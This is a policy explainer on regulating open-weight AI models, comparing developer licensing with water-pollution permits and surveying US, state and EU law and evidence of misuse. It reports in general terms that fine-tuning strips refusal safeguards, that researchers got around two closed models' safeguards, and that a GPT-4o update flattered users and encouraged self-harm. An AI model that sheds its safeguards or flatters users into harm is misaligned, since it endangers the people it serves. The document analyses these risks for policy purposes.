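# Governing Widespread Use of Open-Weight AI When Only Large Developers Can Be Licensed

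## What is the problem, and why compare it with water pollution?

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. During training, a computer adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers, so the public can only send requests and receive answers. Others publish the weights as files, which makes the model "open-weight", and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and change it. People often call such models "open source", though many releases leave out the training data or the full code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025).

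The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months in the first part of 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI's general index of capability. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack and defense skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

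A government can require the few companies that train the most capable models to get a license to train, release or run them. It can't easily license everyone who later downloads a model. Most of those people do nothing harmful with it, but some use it for fraud, hacking or abusive images, and the company that trained the model can't see or stop them. US regulators have worked on a similar problem with water pollution since 1972, when Congress required factories that discharge into rivers to get permits but left farm runoff mostly to voluntary efforts.

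### What publishing weights makes possible

Much of the value of downloading a model comes from fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of that, so people whom no large company would serve can adapt a model for themselves. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal because the model is small enough to run on the phone.

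Researchers benefit too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that some research on how models work internally needs direct access to the weights, which a remote service does not give. Open weights also help with privacy, because a hospital that runs a model on its own machines never has to send patient records to an outside company. Open-weight models can also compete on price. In one test of web-page design, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, beat Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 at a list price of $4.40 against $50 for the same amount of output. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the comparison in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

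Open weights also give users control, because anyone with a copy can keep using the model after its developer raises the price, changes the product or closes down. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, counts this independence from a handful of technology companies among the main arguments for openness.

The economic value of these benefits is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models and had to infer it from research on open-source software. CSET adds that many would-be users lack the data or computing power to do much with a downloaded model. In a survey by Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, 79% of developers used open models and 71% used closed ones, but projects built on open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. The benefits are still real, and heavy rules on users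 would reduce them first, because the broadcaster and the hospital would apply for a license if the law required one, while a fraudster probably would not.

### Why nobody can take a model back

A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, limit or cut off an account, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards meant to stop the model from giving dangerous help, or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy. The copy is an ordinary file and the computing takes place on the user's machine, so nothing needs to pass through the developer.

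After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) draws this contrast. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but users of the old one don't have to install it.

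The safeguards also don't reliably stay in place when someone else runs the model. Some are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a user who runs the model at home can leave them out. Others come from training the model to refuse, and fine-tuning can undo that training. Tse and colleagues point out that this can happen by accident, when someone fine-tunes a model on harmless data.

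*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) includes an objection to treating the removal of safeguards as a problem specific to open weights. Researchers have also used fine-tuning to strip safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model whose developer sold fine-tuning as a service, so keeping weights closed does not prevent the attack. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect a customer's data and cancel the account, while no one has that control over a model file on a private disk.

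### From release to harm

In October 2026 the French company Mistral put the weights of its trillion-parameter model Mistral Large 4 on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Suppose a stranger downloads the model, fine-tunes it until it no longer refuses to write fraudulent messages, and uploads the result under a new name. A second stranger, in another country, rents servers, runs the altered model and sends thousands of letters that seem to come from people's banks, and a pensioner who answers one loses her savings.

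Mistral is the developer in this story, the organization that trained the model from scratch. The first stranger is a modifier, someone who alters a model that another organization trained. The second is a deployer, anyone who runs a model, altered or not, for their own use or for others. Hugging Face and the company that rents out the servers are intermediaries, businesses that operate between a model's release and its use.

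| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own tests; after release, only what others make public | The release, until it happens |
| Hosting site | Uploads, descriptions and download counts | Further downloads from its own pages |
| Modifier | The changes made to the model | Publication of the altered version |
| Cloud provider, if the deployer rents one | The customer's account, payments and volume of computing | Service to that customer |
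| Deployer | Every request and every answer | Any use of that copy |
| Person harmed | The letter, and later the loss | Very little beyond their own precautions |

Only the deployer both knows what is going on and could end it, and in this case the deployer is the criminal. Everyone else has only some of the information or some of the power to stop it. Deleting the altered model from a hosting site helps, since many casual wrongdoers will look no further, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a determined one can still find a copy elsewhere. Some releases don't depend on a hosting site. Mistral distributed an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives this example in its report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

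The pensioner would struggle to sue. She may never learn that an AI model was involved, let alone which one, and even if she did, at least three parties could be to blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats who should be responsible for a harmful modification as an open question.

### Why a license suits developers better than deployers

Licensing works best when there are few people to license. CSET noted that a handful of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, had produced many of the popular open-weight models, which makes overseeing those companies feasible. Derivative models are far more numerous. Hugging Face now hosts over 3 million public models, more than 170,000 of which derive from a single family, Alibaba's Qwen.

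The deployers are harder to count. In *Silent Brothers*, the security researchers SentinelLABS, working with the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for computers that were running Ollama, a free program for using models on one's own hardware, and were open to the internet. Over 293 days they found 175,108 in 130 countries. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so the count leaves out everyone who never changed that setting.

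Large developers are also easy to identify. Training a leading model takes large data centers and a great deal of money, and the company generally wants customers to know about the result. It can be harder to identify who runs the computers that SentinelLABS found, because an investigator who finds one has an internet address but not necessarily a name. Of these computers, 56%, the largest group, were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include ordinary home connections. The researchers could not determine the network type for nearly a fifth.

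A fine or court judgment works on a company that has assets and wants to stay in business. It works much less well on a hobbyist, and hardly at all on someone who owns nothing or lives beyond the court's reach. But a bank that runs an open-weight model is as solvent and easy to find as any developer. A regulator could license it without much trouble, though it is probably among the deployers that least need licensing.

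The contrast is least clear for computing power. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialized chips, which a government can track. Running a finished model takes much less computing power, though the amount depends on the model's size. The memory needed for the weights is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bits used to store each one. At 4 bits per parameter, the most common level of compression in the SentinelLABS scan, a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop. Mistral Large 4, with a trillion parameters, would need about 500 gigabytes and therefore a powerful server.

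Tse and colleagues conclude that the danger of misuse of the very largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced people. Download figures are consistent with this. Among Hugging Face downloads where the model's size is known, 83% are of models with fewer than a billion parameters and 1% are of models with more than 100 billion, as 华尔街见闻 reported in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. This gives some support to the proposal in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that governments should watch computing infrastructure more than the circulation of files. The support weakens as small models improve. According to Mozilla, the best model that runs on one server scored ten points below the leader on a widely used index, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below.

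### The factory pipe and the field

When a factory discharges waste through a pipe, an inspector can measure what comes out and bill the factory. But suppose rain washes fertilizer off forty farms at once, over the surface and through the soil, into the same stream. The inspector can measure the fertilizer in the stream, but can't tell from the sample how much came from each farm.

The pipe is a point source, an identifiable outlet of pollution. The fields are nonpoint sources, from which pollution reaches the water in a scattered way. The Clean Water Act, the main US federal statute on water pollution, defines a point source as a "discernible, confined and discrete conveyance", such as a pipe, a ditch or a large animal feedlot. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Basic Information about Nonpoint Source (NPS) Pollution* explains that every other source of water pollution is nonpoint. The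 legal distinction does not always match the physical one. Congress excluded water that drains off irrigated fields from the definition of point source, even where it leaves through an identifiable ditch, and the Federal Judicial Center's *By the Books* warns judges that the legal and scientific meanings differ. Legislators therefore partly choose who counts as a large source, and the same is true for AI.

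The Act greatly reduced pollution from point sources, according to the textbook chapter *Water Quality Regulations*, and the states now report to EPA that nonpoint pollution is the leading remaining cause of poor water quality. This shift is the main reason for the comparison. To see how it can happen, suppose factories put 60 tons of a pollutant into a river each year and farms put in 40. Permits then cut the factories' discharge by 90%, to 6 tons. The farms' share rises from 40% to 87%, although no farmer has done anything differently. The river is much cleaner, but stricter factory permits could remove at most another 6 tons a year.

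The same would happen with AI if licensed companies kept improving the safeguards on the services they host while people continued to use open-weight models as before. It could happen faster, because people who are refused by a hosted service can download a model instead, whereas waste does not move to farms when factories stop discharging it. For now this is more an expectation than a measured result, because the spread and effects of open-weight models are difficult to track, as Casper and colleagues stress.

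Regulators in both fields have four main instruments. Under a permit system, such as licensing, nobody may carry out an activity until an official has approved it. A standard sets rules for how everyone must carry out an activity, without requiring them to apply first. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay the victim afterwards. An upstream control applies to the making or selling of a harmful product, before it reaches its many users. It could limit what goes into a bag of fertilizer to protect a river, or require an AI model to pass a test before release.

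The SentinelLABS scan gives some reason to consider regulating upstream, at the developers. The machines were scattered over thousands of networks, yet the same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, led on every measure the researchers tried, and each came from a different large company. A rule for those companies would be far easier to enforce than one for the machines' owners, but it would apply only to models not yet released.

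## Whom do current and proposed AI laws reach, and whom do they miss?

By early December 2026, no US statute required a developer to get a license before releasing an AI model. But the federal government had begun to control some releases, and three bills in Congress would let it block models it considers dangerous. Like the state laws and the European Union's AI Act, these measures mostly apply to developers above a certain size. They exclude nearly everyone who modifies or deploys a model, and they may also exclude some developers of large open-weight models.

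### Federal control without a licensing law

OpenAI once publicly favored licenses for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research center CSIS. The federal government later worried that regulation would slow the industry and opposed states' attempts to regulate AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had spent months dismissing national-security concerns about AI. The government's position shifted after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity skills, in April 2026.

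On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers of the most capable ("frontier") models to work with federal agencies on national-security assessments. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release (Mills 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Later that month, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a license for a particular export even though no general rule requires it. The letter covered two models, Mythos and Fable, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills calls the letter the first direct use of US export controls on model weights.

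Any company that might receive such a letter has good reason to volunteer for assessment. By December the arrangement had become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes a bill that requires approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of the administration's current approach.

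Export controls work better for closed models than for open ones because US export regulations generally exclude published software and technology. A license requirement is therefore useful mainly while the developer keeps the weights private. Approval based on executive practice can also end when the president's policy changes, which is one argument for a statute.

### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for testing advanced models. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan has revised her FRONTIER Act, which dates from July.

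| Bill | Whom it covers | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Independent verification organizations | The new regulator, by withholding approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers of frontier models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous |
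| FRONTIER Act | Developers that train very large models, with extra duties for richer ones | Independent verification organizations, for the richest developers | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order |

An independent verification organization is a private auditor that works under a government license. Hashim and colleagues call only MONITOR a full licensing regime. MONITOR's timing suits open-weight models because an official would decide on the license while the developer still controls every copy.

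The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards, with tests before a company uses a model internally and before it releases one. It would also make developers liable for some harm to third parties. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, and it matters even more for open weights. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by about four months, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's most advanced ones well before the tests begin.

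FRONTIER is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, each of the richest developers writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must meet the regulator's minimum requirements, and an auditor judges whether it is adequate.

None of the bills had become law by early December. SAFE is the only one with sponsors from both parties. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any unfinished bill expires with it, so the sponsors will have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

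For much of 2026, the drafts would also have overridden state AI laws. Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a three-year override in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block models and an override of state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The three December bills leave stronger state laws in place. Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling" when she and her cosponsors published its outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

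### What the FRONTIER Act would do about published weights

The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) shows in detail how a law for large developers might treat open weights. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and laws use the number used in training as a rough measure of a model's power.

Under the bill, a developer is "deploying" a model when it makes the model available for others to use, modify or copy, which includes publishing the weights. Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on a new model's risks no later than the model's release. Suppose a company has sold access to a closed model for a year and then decides to publish the weights. The bill lists the release of weights as an example of a "substantial modification" when the release makes a new risk assessment necessary.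 In that case, the company would have to publish another report, but it would not need anyone's approval to release the weights.

The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also apply to fine-tuned versions of the model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. It would not bind a stranger who downloaded the weights and works alone. A court might have to decide whether it binds a hosting site that keeps offering the file.

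Emergency orders are also temporary. A provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A developer that ignores an order risks a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. An order issued after an open-weight model's release would stop the developer from distributing more copies but would leave existing copies running.

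The bill's definition of harm excludes even more than the list of people it covers. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If criminals used altered models to defraud 100,000 pensioners of $20,000 each, the losses would total $2 billion, but the definition would exclude them because each fraud falls far below the threshold.

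The drafters did not have to include the single-incident test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June, left the test out of its definition of catastrophic risk. This left more room to add up many small harms. The draft still put its duties on developers, though, and PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) reports that it left most deployers outside its direct scope.

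### How the states measure size

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who trains a model with more compute than this is a "frontier developer" and must publish information about the model and report serious incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same two thresholds.

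Illinois has since enacted SB 315. Like the other two laws, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws require developers to disclose how they manage risk, but a compliant developer can publish its weights without state approval. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's implementation of its law to influence AI policy elsewhere in the country and abroad (*Trust but Verify*, 2026).

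Revenue is a questionable test for developers that give their models away, because a company could spend a great deal on an open-weight model and earn almost nothing from it. Counting affiliates' revenue solves this where the developer belongs to a large group, as Qwen's developer does, but not where an investor or a government pays for the training. California and New York at least apply their basic duties regardless of revenue. The June federal draft would have exempted every developer with $50 million or less in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

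The July FRONTIER text classifies developers by both revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer must have revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development costs. For a "very large" developer, which must hire a licensed auditor, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in costs. A company that spent $900 million training a model above 10^26 FLOP and published it would have to provide a risk report and incident reports, but would not need a safety framework or an audit.

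### The European thresholds

The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold carries "systemic risk", meaning a risk with a significant impact across the EU. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model as capable as those above it.

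The Act has a limited exemption for open-source models. A developer that publishes the weights under a free license, together with information about the model's architecture and use, doesn't have to prepare the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so developers of the most powerful models have the same testing duties whether the weights are open or closed.

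The Commission's 2025 guidelines also generally treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the "provider" of the new version, with a developer's duties for the change, if the modification used more than one third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

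A worked example shows how high that is. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Two of them produce the model's prediction, and four work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, enough text to fill several hundred novels:

6 × 70 billion × 100 million = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

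At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a realistic sustained rate for a recent data-center chip, one chip would need about 29 hours for this amount of computing. Eight chips would need less than four hours. The table compares the job with the thresholds that might apply.

| Threshold | FLOP | How many times larger than the job |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 80,000 |
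| One third of the training of the same model, if it learned from 15 trillion tokens | 2.1 × 10^24 | 50,000 |
| One third of the EU's substitute figure for other models | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 800 |
| FRONTIER, California and New York | 10^26 | About 2.4 million |

To reach the first threshold, the modifier would have to train on about 8 trillion tokens, which is closer to building a new model than to adjusting an old one. The one-third rule therefore covers a company that rebuilds a model on a large scale but does not cover ordinary fine-tuning. This leaves out harmful as well as harmless fine-tuning, because training on 100 million tokens takes the same amount of computing whether the text is medical records or fraudulent letters.

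### Developers and users below the thresholds

Training-compute thresholds also exempt some developers of large open-weight models, because many of these models use only part of their network for each token and so need much less compute to train. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 40 billion at a time, training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is roughly a third of the EU threshold and less than a twenty-fifth of the American one. Such a model could be among the largest ever published, and its developer would still have no duties under the American thresholds. In Europe, the developer would have only the lighter duties for open-source models, unless the Commission designated the model.

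This gap could widen as training becomes more efficient, because a developer will need less computing to reach the same capability. The Commission can amend the EU threshold to keep up. The July FRONTIER text requires the regulator to consider efficiency when it reviews the thresholds every two years, but authorizes it only to raise them. If dangerous models appeared below 10^26 FLOP, the regulator would have to ask Congress for a lower threshold.

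The American thresholds are less clear about someone who modifies a model that is already above them. FRONTIER counts the original training run together with any fine-tuning "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On a loose reading, a hobbyist who spends one evening fine-tuning a published model of 10^26 FLOP becomes a frontier developer, and the bill would require risk reports from thousands of hobbyists. The more natural reading is that each developer is responsible only for its own computing, because the bill defines a frontier developer as someone who trained a model using that much computing power. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean W. Ball at least distinguishes models that people can download from those that a company serves over the internet, so lawmakers could attach different duties to each.

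All of these laws mostly leave out deployers, though other laws still apply to them. Fraud committed with a chatbot, for example, is still a crime. The AI Act has some rules for organizations that use AI, such as a duty to label deepfakes, but its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. In the United States, even the July version of FRONTIER, which would have overridden state laws on developers' catastrophic risks, left states free to regulate deployers and users. These laws lack a way to prevent harm by people who operate on too small a scale to be noticed until someone complains.

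### The case for high thresholds

One argument for high thresholds is that regulators have limited capacity. The July FRONTIER text requires an audit report on each very large developer at least every six months, or at least ten reports a year for five developers. Applying the same rule to each of the more than 170,000 public models derived from Qwen would require more than 340,000. Even a system limited to the largest companies could strain the government. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a requirement for approval before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute counts roughly five frontier companies, few enough that government testing could be faster and more independent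 than testing by a new industry of private assessors.

Cost is another reason. The auditors need access to a developer's records, staff and systems. A large company can afford this, though the industry still objects. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a warning from Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice that similar provisions in the bill could put trade secrets and private records at risk. For a small modifier such as the te reo Māori broadcaster, one audit could cost far more than the fine-tuning it examined.

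With a threshold based on computing power, developers can also tell early whether the law will apply, because they plan how much computing power to buy before they start training. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would follow the risk more closely, but a developer might learn whether its model crossed the threshold only after testing the finished model, and two testers could disagree.

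These arguments work well for modifiers. To cover the fine-tuner in the example, the EU would have to lower its first threshold by a factor of about 80,000, which would also cover universities, hospitals and hobbyists. The arguments are weaker for the developer of a trillion-parameter open-weight model that falls below 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could easily find such developers, and testing their models before release could prevent harm by many later users. A legislature could cover these developers by lowering the threshold for developers alone, or by adding a capability test for models whose weights a developer plans to publish. Neither change would require people who download the models to get a license.

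## How much harm comes from open-weight models in many hands?

AI laws leave out most of the people who use downloaded models. How much that matters depends on how much harm the models cause, and the evidence varies widely by type of harm. Researchers have counted deepfake models and abusive images, documented a few cyberattacks, and run many tests of what open-weight models could do in a cyberattack. For biological weapons, the evidence is mostly forecasts.

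### Sexual imagery

The best measurements are of deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of real people. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute searched Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models. They found 34,439 models their makers had tagged "Celebrity", which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. One of these models depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Most are small add-ons to an open-weight image generator, and someone with a few dozen photographs and a good home computer can make one. The researchers also checked about 2,000 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand and found that 96% depicted women.

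Far fewer people make these models than use them. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the Civitai models, and one account had uploaded 975. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open-weight image generator called Flux. In December, 44% of new Flux add-ons on Civitai were for making deepfakes. The timing suggests that one developer's release can increase the supply of harmful variants within months, though cheaper fine-tuning methods were spreading at the same time.

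These are counts of models and downloads, and nobody knows how many images people made with the models. One download might produce no pictures or thousands, and not all of them would be sexual. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and far fewer "nude", but Civitai's rules gave them a reason not to be open about a model's purpose.

In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK-based watchdog, assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found 6,310 images, about 40% more images than in all of 2025, according to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

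The growth has been less steady than it looks from these figures. The two-year total in IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* implies roughly 7,000 still images in 2024, so the number of stills fell in 2025 before it rose again. The IWF's analysts think some makers switched to video when open-source video models appeared. The count also depends on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them. AI still accounts for a small share of the images, about 1% in 2025 (4,586 of 449,298), according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

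Published counts don't show how much of this comes from open-weight models, because they do not divide the images by the model that made them. The IWF also can't see the many models and images that offenders keep on offline devices or share over encrypted networks. But it calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders, and its analysts have seen dark-web forums ban members for using cloud services, because the company that runs such a service might identify them. This is good evidence that monitoring deters offenders and that they look for unmonitored tools.

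Reports from children are even harder to trace to a model. In the first half of 2026, the IWF's Report Remove service received 420 reports that included imagery the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The fakes might come from an open-weight model, a commercial "nudify" app or ordinary photo editing.

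### Hacking and fraud

Investigators of a cyberattack can seldom tell which model the attacker used. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the model in a July 2026 report only because the attacker's AI agent had accidentally put his files on the open internet. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, had connected the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek to a program that let it run commands on a computer. Once he gave it a task, the agent searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded published attack code and changed targets when an attempt failed. It found three systems running vulnerable versions of one program but did not break into any of them. He also worked by hand with conventional tools, and that way he stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

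The attacker used DeepSeek through its developer's own online service, not a downloaded copy, so the company could have seen his requests and closed his account. The attack would have been possible even if DeepSeek had never published its weights, so it shouldn't be counted as a harm from open weights. Unit 42 also found signs that he had tried Western services. OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was his.

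The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 reported in August that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began to give routine work to AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. This only compares attacks before and after the change, and the groups might have expanded anyway. The researchers could not always identify the model, as the security news site OODAloop notes. One group had used DeepSeek to write attack code, while another had used Claude Code, from the closed developer Anthropic, according to CybersecAsia. The more capable open-weight model Kimi K3 cost too much for hackers to use widely. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at 4 bits each the weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes.

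In most known cases, AI has made existing kinds of attack faster or cheaper. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) found little fully autonomous hacking in the first half of the year. One of its examples, the Android malware PromptSpy, used Google's closed model Gemini to navigate the screens of different phones.

The evidence on fraud is weaker. A fraudulent letter usually carries no trace of the model that wrote it, and nobody seems to have counted losses by model. Criminals may use open-weight models for fraud on a large scale, or they may mostly use ordinary chatbots, which can also write polite letters that appear to come from banks.

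Developers of closed models can produce much better figures about their own customers. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that used its models for cyber operations. Of these, 560 had used them to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 for the harder job of moving through a network after breaking in. The share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study period to 56% in the second. Nobody can compile such a list for downloaded models. Comparing known cases would make closed models look more dangerous than open ones, partly because the developers of closed models can see the misuse.

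### What open-weight models can do in tests

Tests avoid the problem of hidden use, but they measure ability, not harm. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explained its estimate that leading open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. For each leading open-weight model, the testers looked for a closed model with a similar score and counted the months between their releases.

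The testers used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and each model had five attempts at each. The easiest suited a data analyst with little knowledge of security, and the hardest suited someone with ten years' experience. The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and the testers averaged each model's progress over ten runs.

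| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. The newer open-weight models also cost less to run than the closed ones. A full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek did not get as far as a weaker closed model released seven months earlier.

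AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it comes from fewer tests. The simulated networks also had no staff trying to stop the intruder, which makes them easier to break into than a well-defended company's network. But the testers did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. A separate study put the lag of an earlier model, GLM-5, at 5.7 months, according to a newsletter by Jack Clark that 4o4 AI reposted.

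A short lag can still leave a wide gap in ability. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot, published the weights. They found it "significantly below" the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Closed models had improved unusually fast that spring, so a model that matched the best of February was far behind by July. AISI does not predict whether open-weight models will make the same gains.

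Irregular, another evaluator, reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. At the end of 2025, every model with a published result scored zero on a set of long attack scenarios. Closed models solved some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so a few months later. The closed models were still clearly better at continuing a long operation after setbacks.

Safeguards made little difference in these tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused AISI's requests, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, according to the news site TechInformed. Where safeguards do work, users can usually remove them cheaply, and thousands of variants without them are already available on Hugging Face (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*). Many people who download these variants may only want a model that doesn't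 refuse to write a murder scene, so the number of variants is a poor guide to the number of crimes. Moonshot has since tried to reduce the hacking ability itself in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

### Biology

The evidence on biology concerns what models can do rather than actual harm. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AI models now outperform experts with PhDs at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. It also estimates from outside data that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months overall. These findings suggest that open-weight models have such skills already or will soon.

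That is an inference, not a test result. AISI warns that its July figures cover only hacking and don't support conclusions about other abilities. If a developer removed biological material from a model's training data, the model might be months behind in programming but years behind in virology. Even with good advice on an experiment, a person would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon.

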